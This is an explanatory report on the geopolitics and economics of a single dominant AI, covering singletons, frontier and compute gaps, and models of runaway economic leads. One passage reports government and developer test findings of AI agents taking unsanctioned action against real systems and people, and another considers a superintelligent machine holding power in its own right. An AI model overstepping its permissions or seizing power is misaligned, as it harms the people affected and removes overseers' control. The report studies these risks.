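# What a Single Dominant AI Would Mean for Other States

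## What would a single dominant AI be, and how close is the world to one?

A few companies in the United States and China make most general-purpose artificial intelligence, meaning software that can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at a given time are usually called frontier AI, and several firms currently have models at that level. A single dominant AI would be one model, or one family of models, so far ahead of the rest that whoever controlled it could decide how everyone else used AI, and perhaps decide many other matters too. Nearly every state would have no control over it.

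Much of the writing on this prospect assumes superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, which nobody has built. Some kinds of dominance don't need it. A country with the only good AI for programming or drug design could charge what it liked, or refuse to sell, even if its systems were not much better than today's. The much stronger claim that a leader could overpower every other state does depend on superintelligence or something close to it.

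### Singletons and decisive leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code could qualify, if it spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and could check who was complying. A singleton could let people pursue quite different aims, as a liberal state does, and step in only on a few matters such as security.

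AI is one of the routes to a singleton. An agency that gained what Bostrom called a decisive lead, through a breakthrough in AI or some comparable technology, could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its own security depended. He later called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Such an advantage is the capacity to create a singleton, which is an arrangement of the world. If a state had that capacity and never used it, no singleton would exist, though every other government would know that one could. A singleton could also come about by treaty, without anyone first having held a decisive lead.

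Bostrom saw many advantages in a good singleton. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could also prevent the outcome that most concerns other states, in which a single state or small group gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or take an enormous share of resources. He pointed out that a singleton set up in advance might have divided the gains more fairly.

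Bostrom's case against a singleton is that everyone's future would depend on it. When a state ruins its economy today, competitors overtake it, its people can leave, foreign technology spreads into it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. Other states may even invade. None of these correctives would work under a singleton, because nothing would exist outside it. With good enough surveillance, Bostrom thought, a singleton might be stable for ever.

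Bostrom judged it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. The evidence is thin and rests largely on a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. A trend towards larger units doesn't show that they will merge into one, and United Nations membership has grown from 51 states at its founding to 193 now. Bostrom also named forces that work against a singleton, such as the wide use of cryptography, and warned that trying to create one by force would bring serious losses wherever opponents had significant powers of their own.

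### A state, a company or the machine itself

A single dominant AI could be controlled by a state, by a company, or by nobody. Outsiders would face very different problems in each case.

If a state controls the dominant AI, outsiders deal with a government that decides who may use it and on what terms, and that can also use it for its own army and economy. This is bad for a weak neighbour, but the situation is at least familiar. Governments can trade or negotiate with a stronger government, form alliances against it, arm themselves, or try to win over its public.

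A company wants foreign customers, which gives it a reason to keep serving them that a government may not share. But no foreign voter or treaty binds it, and it can change its prices or withdraw its product as it pleases. Its independence is limited, though, because its home government can give it orders, as the American government did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to two frontier models. AI companies also rely on other firms' hardware. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud firms. It is hard to see how a company could defy its government while relying on rented data centres in that government's territory. Company control therefore tends to become state control whenever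 the home government is able and willing to step in. It remains a separate problem mainly where the government is too weak, too slow or too dependent on the company to do so.

The remaining possibility is a system that holds power in its own right. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. The people and government of the country that built it would then be outsiders too, so the difference between the leading state and the others would no longer matter. The effects on all of them would depend on the machine's goals. It might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bargaining and deterrence both depend on a counterpart that wants or fears something, and nobody knows whether such a machine would.

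Current AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, and by two frontier developers. Each reported AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests, and AISI counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. These events are a reason to take seriously the possibility of an AI itself holding power, but they fall far short of showing that any existing system could do so against a state.

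The rest of this report is mainly about control by a state, and covers control by a company where that changes the conclusions. "The leading state" or "the leader" means the state under whose jurisdiction the dominant AI is built and run.

### The states left outside

A non-leading state is any state that doesn't control frontier AI, but that category is too broad to be useful by itself. Such a state's options depend on what it has that the leader needs or fears.

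Some states supply inputs that the leader cannot easily replace. Taiwan is the clearest example, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits onto those chips. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment. Each of these states could in principle hurt the leader by withholding what it supplies.

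Nuclear-armed states can threaten retaliation regardless of how advanced their technology industries are. If the United States were the leader, eight other states could do so: Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Whether their arsenals would still deter a leader with vastly better AI is a separate question.

Other states have leverage as customers because they are rich or large. This group includes India, Brazil, the Gulf monarchies and the European Union, which acts as a single market. A seller that stayed away would lose their business, and they can set conditions for entering their markets.

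Most states, including Malawi and Laos, have no input to withhold, no arsenal and not much of a market. They depend on the goodwill of others, freely available technology, and allies in international bodies.

These kinds of state overlap. Japan is both a supplier and a rich market, and France has nuclear weapons and belongs to the EU. North Korea has nuclear weapons but few other strengths. China is the hardest to classify. If the leader were American, China would by definition be a non-leading state, but it would have nuclear weapons, a vast market, its own chip industry and AI companies not far behind the best.

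"Middle power" is the common name for states that are neither dominant nor helpless, but scholars of international relations have never agreed on what it covers. Some define it by material and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI have often used it more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions in August 2026, found that usage too narrow. It leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample, and gives little weight to Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They instead define an AI middle power by its position, as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional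 influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models and what developers must demonstrate.

To decide which countries host a frontier developer, they used the threshold in a 2025 California law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train their own models, but the estimated computing power used for those models is below the threshold.

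This hold is often weak. Only 22 percent of the provisions Schwab and colleagues collected are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The study's definition also focuses on regulation, which suits its purpose, but for dominance it makes sense to count industry and military weight too. A middle power is then any non-leading state with enough market, industry, military weight or regulatory reach to influence how others build or use AI. By this broader definition, the Netherlands is a middle power because of ASML, regardless of its laws.

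### How long the lead is

The main obstacle to dominance is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others through trade, copying, leaks or theft. AI spreads fastest through open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it has learned in training. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private and gives customers access through an interface that it can shut off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model, and publication can't be undone. The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how far a state would fall back if the leader cut it off tomorrow, provided that the state had the chips to run open-weight models.

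Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its table for May 2026, the best OpenAI model scored about 159, the best models from Google and Anthropic scored between 156 and 157, and the best from Meta scored 155. The margins of error overlap widely. Epoch AI calculated elsewhere that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Meta was less than four months behind OpenAI. The leading firm also changes often. On the central estimates, the top place passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again between November 2025 and March 2026.

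That May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year, or 8 points on the index. The lag in months is counted from the date when a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now. At 14 points a year, though, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, which may be a better guide to how much a state would lose by having to rely on open models. The index covers only models that people can test, and Epoch's table lists at least one unreleased Google system without a score. If a company kept a much better model to itself, these figures would not reflect it.

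Hacking ability matters more than most skills for power between states, and governments have tested it with some care. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short problems, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that take an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The models also had to break into and cross simulated networks alone. The main test of this kind was a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was already behind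 the frontier when it was released. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of January to September 2025.

Tests of hacking ability differ, so the safest reading is that open models have stayed around half a year behind closed ones rather than steadily catching up. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from before April 2026. That month, two new American closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and the institute cautioned that open models might not repeat them. CAISI, its American counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2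 in a joint test by the two institutes but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimate, from October 2026. It puts the best open model on cyber tasks, by then GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A state that had lost all access to American models could do the same.

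The gap between the United States and China is similar in size. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, however, says that the performance gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have swapped the lead several times since early 2025. It put the top American model just 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Part of the disagreement arises because Epoch measures the gap in months and Stanford measures it in percent. On Epoch's index, the best open Chinese model of spring 2026 was only about 5 percent below the best American one, but making up that 5 percent still takes months. The two sources do disagree about whether China has ever led, but neither places it far behind the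 United States.

### Who has the computers

Computing power is much less evenly spread than test performance, and it is harder to copy because data centres have to be built. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. An earlier Epoch AI count, from May 2025, covered large clusters of AI chips and put about three-quarters in the United States and 15 percent in China. The methods differ too much for the two figures to show a trend. Either way, Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, now have very little AI computing power.

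China's position is weaker than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. That share could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power China had. The true number could be less than half or more than double that estimate.

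Companies' ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates, with some caution, that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, running open models, and uses such as choosing which advertisements people see.

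The same newsletter illustrates how fast that could change. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world as a whole triples its own. Their share then grows by a third annually, so after t years it is 0.2 × (4/3)^t, or about 40 percent after two and a half years and a little over 80 percent after five. This is not a forecast, and Epoch AI observed that once the two firms used most of the world's chips, they could grow no faster than the industry as a whole. For their computing power to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

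### What stands between this and dominance

In late 2026, no state or company dominates AI. Two states are far ahead of all others, and the stronger, the United States, is home to several firms that share the frontier. It is much closer to dominance than any company is. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta keep one another in check as businesses, but they are all American, so their competition does little to reassure a government in Nairobi or Jakarta if Washington can give orders to all of them at once.

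The American lead would have to grow to become dominance. As long as progress is steady, being seven months behind is an inconvenience, because the follower reaches the same level seven months later. The delay would matter much more in an intelligence explosion, the rapid and self-reinforcing progress that might follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Seven months could then contain more change than the previous ten years. The longer-term danger depends on whether a lead in AI helps the leader extend it in this way. The present figures cannot settle that question, because they come from a period in which this had not visibly happened.

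For a single AI to dominate, the diffusion of strong models would also have to stop. The strongest open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, so other countries' fallback depends on a handful of Chinese companies continuing to give away their best models and getting enough chips to produce them. Neither is certain. Alibaba already offers some of its better models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own interface, as American companies do. If Beijing decided that open release no longer served its interests, or if Chinese developers ran short of chips, third countries would lose their fallback even if Washington took no new action against them.

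A company has further to go than a state. It would have to get far ahead of three or four well-funded rivals, some of which own the computers it runs on, and then keep its government from taking control of its AI. A state could skip the first step by directing all its firms together.

Even then, the leader would rely on others to stay ahead. American control of frontier AI will depend on foreign supplies as long as a factory in Taiwan makes nearly all the chips and a Dutch company makes the machines inside it. Several of the other states also have nuclear weapons, and a lead in AI has not yet made those weapons useless.

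## Could one country or company come to produce most of the world's output?

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a fifth. For either to produce most of it, its economy would have to grow much faster than everyone else's for years. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how AI might make this possible. Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He was interested in this route because it could let a country gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He called his conclusions tentative and set aside whether other states would use force to stop the leader.

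Davidson's argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can do, including physical work through robots. No such AI exists today.

### How a larger economy could pull away

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. When two economies grow by the same percentage every year, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still would be after a century if both grew at the same rate.

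AGI could change this because it would let a country turn output into more workers. A rich country can already buy more machines, but it can't quickly add more people to run them. With AGI, it could spend its output on chips and robots that do people's work, produce more with them, and spend the proceeds on more of both. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

Davidson's charts assume that an economy's growth rate equals its size times a constant, k, so an economy three times as large has three times the growth rate. This assumption gives the formula Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the economy's starting size and t is time.

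Suppose the leader's output starts at 3 and everyone else's combined output starts at 1, so the leader has 75 percent of the total. When kt reaches 0.30, the leader's output is 3/(1 − 0.90) = 30, and the others' is 1/(1 − 0.30) = 1.43. When kt reaches 0.33, the leader's output is 300 and the others' is 1.49. The leader's share is then over 99 percent, even though the others' output has grown by about half.

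A moment later, when kt reaches one third, the formula gives the leader infinite output. That is impossible, so the formula can only apply until shortages of energy, land or new ideas slow growth. But the leader can pull far ahead without anything near infinite growth. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than a follower's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, that is a 14-year lead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but more growth happens in those 14 years. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's. This would require world output to double every couple of years, compared with roughly every thirty years for a typical country now.

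### The need for half of the world's output

The leader's 75 percent starting share in the example matters because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy than like separate ones. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and tried to grow on its own, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc with 75 percent and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

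He thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70 percent of the total. The same calculation would give China two-thirds. This illustrates scale more than it offers a forecast, since Britain's rise took four centuries, started from a tiny share and never came close to half of world output.

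An alliance could reach half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25 percent, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together they produce 50.5 percent, so the alliance would have a majority only if almost every member stayed.

No country is self-sufficient, though. A leader that stopped trading would have to work out for itself what ASML and other foreign suppliers know, and its output would fall sharply. Davidson doesn't think this would protect the other countries. If every country's output fell to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw unless it got terms that let it keep growing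 faster than the others.

His example assumes that everyone would lose equally, but they might not. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it because it can't get chips, while the others lose only half of theirs. Each side is left with 20 percent of the original world output, so the leader no longer has a majority. The outcome depends on how much each side relies on the other's supplies, and American AI currently relies on Taiwanese factories.

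Another objection is that the leading bloc would set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

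That answer works better for a country than for an alliance. On his own figures, the United States already makes up about half of the bloc it would lead. If AI raised that share further, then by the same reasoning the United States could outgrow its allies, just as the bloc could outgrow everyone else. A shared ideology would not be enough to protect Japan and Germany from that.

### Could followers copy fast enough?

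Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. This is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods. Methods for building AI spread the same way. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to an AI can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

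Trade would spread the technology further. AGI would give the United States an enormous supply of mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. American companies would want to combine their AI with these resources. For example, their AI might show workers in a German factory how to convert the plant to make robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. Much of the new industry would therefore be outside the United States, regardless of who kept the profits.

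To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many sales that would make both companies richer, because those sales also help the buyer's country learn to make the product. A country that wants the largest possible share of world output must therefore turn down trades that would make it richer now. Davidson doubts that a democracy with competing companies would do this to other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would cut off authoritarian states, as they have begun to do with chips, or that a small group would seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its economy.

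He may underestimate how readily an elected government would block sales to friendly countries, given the American order of June 2026. But that order covered only two AI models. For its country to outgrow the rest of the world, a government would also have to block sales of the machines, medicines and robots that AI had helped design.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that diffusion would help followers much less than Davidson expects. To copy a product, engineers have to get hold of it, work out how it is made and set up their own production. If AI let the leader invent things 100 times faster than people do now, while the followers' engineers still worked at human speed, every product would be out of date before the followers had copied it. A six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at today's pace. Spying would also become harder, because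 no human would know the important secrets.

Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, as long as the followers have good AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good the followers' AI would be. Chinese and open-weight models have recently trailed the best American ones by around half a year, a lag that would matter far more in an intelligence explosion. Davidson roughly estimated that a six-month lead could then give the leader a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more able. He accepted that German companies using Chinese AI might fail to keep up with the leader in those conditions.

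But he expected the explosion to end once better software stopped bringing large gains, and he thought followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed many years to build its factories and robots, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to build so quickly that it would already own more than half of the world's useful machinery by the time followers had comparable AI. Neither has evidence about how fast robots could build more robots, and that speed would largely decide who was right.

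### Claims on space

Even a huge lead might not last. Once the leader had invented nearly everything there is to invent, its technology would stop improving, and the others would eventually catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by using its lead to claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest could in principle raise its output a billionfold, unless it ran out of materials first.

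Suppose a country had 90 percent of world output and claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Its share would be no larger than before, but would no longer depend on better technology, so followers couldn't end its dominance by copying its technology. If the first to arrive could shut everyone else out, a country with only 60 percent of world output might claim more than 90 percent of the resources. Davidson doesn't know whether that is likely. If it isn't, claiming resources in space could only make existing dominance permanent.

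This is the most speculative part of his case. It requires an industry in space that is very far from existing, and other states would have strong reasons to interfere once they saw one country building it.

### A company on its own

Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to produce most of the world's output, but that the idea is more plausible than it sounds. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate AI research and then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

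A company with the dominant AI would still need factories, robots and other physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, roughly four times its yearly output, so no company could buy more than half. It would have to build machines that make more machines, and do so before a rival broke its monopoly. If the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and its monopoly lasts nine months, doubling its capital every month would give it $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. Doubling every two months would give it about $23 trillion, or 5 percent of the total. Doubling once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, would give it only $1.7 trillion.

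He later decided he should have used the speed possible after an intelligence explosion, when better AI might have found much faster ways to build. This made him less sceptical about a company's chances, though he still thought they were low.

A company has one advantage over a country. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, while a government has to restrain many separate companies that all want to sell. But the company's home government would have to let it gain more industrial strength than the state itself had. This is hard to believe, since the American government already tells AI companies whom they may serve.

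### Would growth speed up at all?

All these arguments assume that AGI would accelerate growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a large acceleration, although standard economic theory gives his view some support. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the theory and the main objections to it. It finds that if AI can replace people in most or all tasks, growth models generally predict explosive growth, which it defines as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year.

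Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could grow by more than 30 percent a year even without further improvement in technology. They assume that the computing hardware to replace one average American worker costs about $15,000, which requires AI software as efficient as the human brain. They also assume that society saves at least a fifth of its income and invests it in AI workers and machines. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against much confidence in that number.

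Other economists expect tasks that AI can't speed up to limit growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every such "weak link". Suppose that a product takes 100 hours of work and AI eliminates 99 of those hours. Output per worker rises a hundredfold, then stops rising until someone speeds up the remaining work. The theory isn't settled, however. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

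Bottlenecks alone don't rule out dominance either. If a country raised its output a hundredfold while other countries' output didn't grow, it would produce nearly all of the world's output, even if its growth then stopped. To end its dominance, the others would need to make the same gains soon afterwards.

Forecasts are much more modest than these models. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 percent. He based his estimate on the tasks that current kinds of AI can help with, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that could do every job. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) is more useful here because it asked people to suppose much stronger AI. The people surveyed were academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, successful forecasters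 and members of the general public. The median answer in every group was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5 percent a year.

The economists also considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they still expected growth of only 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. If the American economy grew by 3.5 percent a year for 25 years and the rest of the world by 2.5 percent, the American share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 30 percent, still far below half.

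In reasons published by the Forecasting Research Institute, several of the economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever kept up double-digit growth. This is weak evidence about AGI, which has no precedent either. Some also argued that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. That is a better reason for doubt, because even very clever software would have to wait for them, at least until robots could build them much faster.

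### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

A country could also pull ahead without explosive growth if its advantages strengthened one another faster than followers could catch up. Sytsma (2026) modelled this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage* for RAND, an American research organisation. He uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that reinforces itself, so that followers can no longer catch up unless a large shock intervenes. The term refers only to resources, and a country with such an advantage would not necessarily be able to make others obey it.

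The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal on that measure. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a threefold advantage becomes ninefold.

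Three equations give the yearly change in each gap, written here with a prime:

Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + βΔz̄

Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)₊

Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λx is −0.14, followers copy fast enough to halve the technology gap every five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens on its own because the leader uses its better AI to develop still better AI, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

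The other terms link the gaps. β is how much the leader's technology improves through experience of using AI, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens the use of AI. Δz̄ is the deployment that the hardware can support, which is the smaller of Δz and Δh. The term with τ slows deployment when it gets ahead of hardware, and is zero otherwise. μ is how strongly the leader's advantage in income per person, Δy, feeds into more hardware. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, Δy is Δx + Δz.

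Suppose hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, so each gap would close if nothing else affected it. The leader can still pull further ahead if βρ > λxλz. Once the push from better technology balances the deployment gap's tendency to close, that gap equals ρΔx/|λz|. Substituting this into the first equation shows that learning widens the technology gap at a rate of βρ/|λz|, while copying closes it at a rate of |λx|. The technology gap therefore grows when βρ is greater than |λx| × |λz|, which equals λxλz because both numbers are negative.

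Scarce hardware changes the condition to βμ > λx(λh + μ), again assuming that the gaps would close on their own. The leader can't deploy more AI than its hardware supports, but it can spend its extra income on more hardware. It can then use more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. A chip shortage therefore slows the leader at first but may later protect its lead, since a poorer follower can't afford to build as many data centres.

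Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving quickly and advantages fade. The "stable gap" has moderate learning and moderate copying. In the "flywheel", technology spreads fast, but the leader learns a great deal from using AI and deploys each improvement widely. Putting his values into the two conditions gives these results:

| Case | βρ against λxλz (plentiful hardware) | βμ against λx(λh + μ) (scarce hardware) |
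|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625: gap closes | 0.0005 < 0.06: gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225: gap widens | 0.01 < 0.015: gap closes |
| Flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04: gap widens | 0.09 > 0.02: gap widens |

The stable gap depends on hardware being scarce. With enough chips for everyone, the same learning and copying would let the leader pull away. In the flywheel, a leader could pull away even if followers copied its technology quickly. Sytsma set β and ρ at 0.9, near the top of the range he allowed. With his other flywheel values, anything above 0.2 would meet both conditions, but the gap would widen much more slowly. He found no historical evidence for choosing either value.

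### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with different values for the unknown quantities. In 20 to 24 percent of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the two blocs converged. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the remaining runs, the leader pulled away slowly and was on average about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

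A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly affected how many runs converged. In the equations, whether a leader pulls away doesn't depend on its head start, so if gaps tend to close, even a large early lead eventually disappears.

A hundredfold gap in income per person would bring the United States close to the dominance that Davidson describes. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If everyone else had equal incomes and Americans had 100 times as much, the United States would produce about 80 percent of the world's output. With the same advantage, a country with a thousandth of the world's people would produce only about 9 percent, so a small country could lead and become very rich without producing most of the world's output.

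Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had an intelligence explosion, meaning a positive λx. The loop from income to hardware drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone drove it in the remaining two. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others usually took longer.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the unknown quantities, so they are not the chances of real outcomes. He gave every value in a range an equal chance of being drawn. The range for λx ran from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of it was positive, and in this model a positive λx always makes the leader pull away. Most runs therefore diverged because of the range he chose. The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Both run from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, whereas λxλz can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative.

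The results depend heavily on whether λx is positive. With uniform draws, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx and 1,500 a negative one. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 percent of those with a negative one. Someone who thought λx had only a 10 percent chance of being positive, but accepted the rest of the model, should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent.

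The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma started from estimates that automated research could make AI software improve three to six times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would survive copying and leaks. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about something close to this last assumption. If followers could copy nearly everything in time, this reason for a positive λx would disappear.

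Trade, alliances and leaks could also help followers, but the model includes them only through the fixed rates at which gaps close. Those rates don't increase as the gap grows, although a bigger gap leaves followers with more to copy. Sytsma notes that if they did, some runaway leads could become very large but limited ones. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that people can keep it under control. He finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible if AI replaces labour only partly, but it might develop more slowly.

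### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. He compared two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for it to build more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on approved suppliers. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

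| Cause of the gap | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Intelligence explosion | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Other causes | Denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Other causes | Containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

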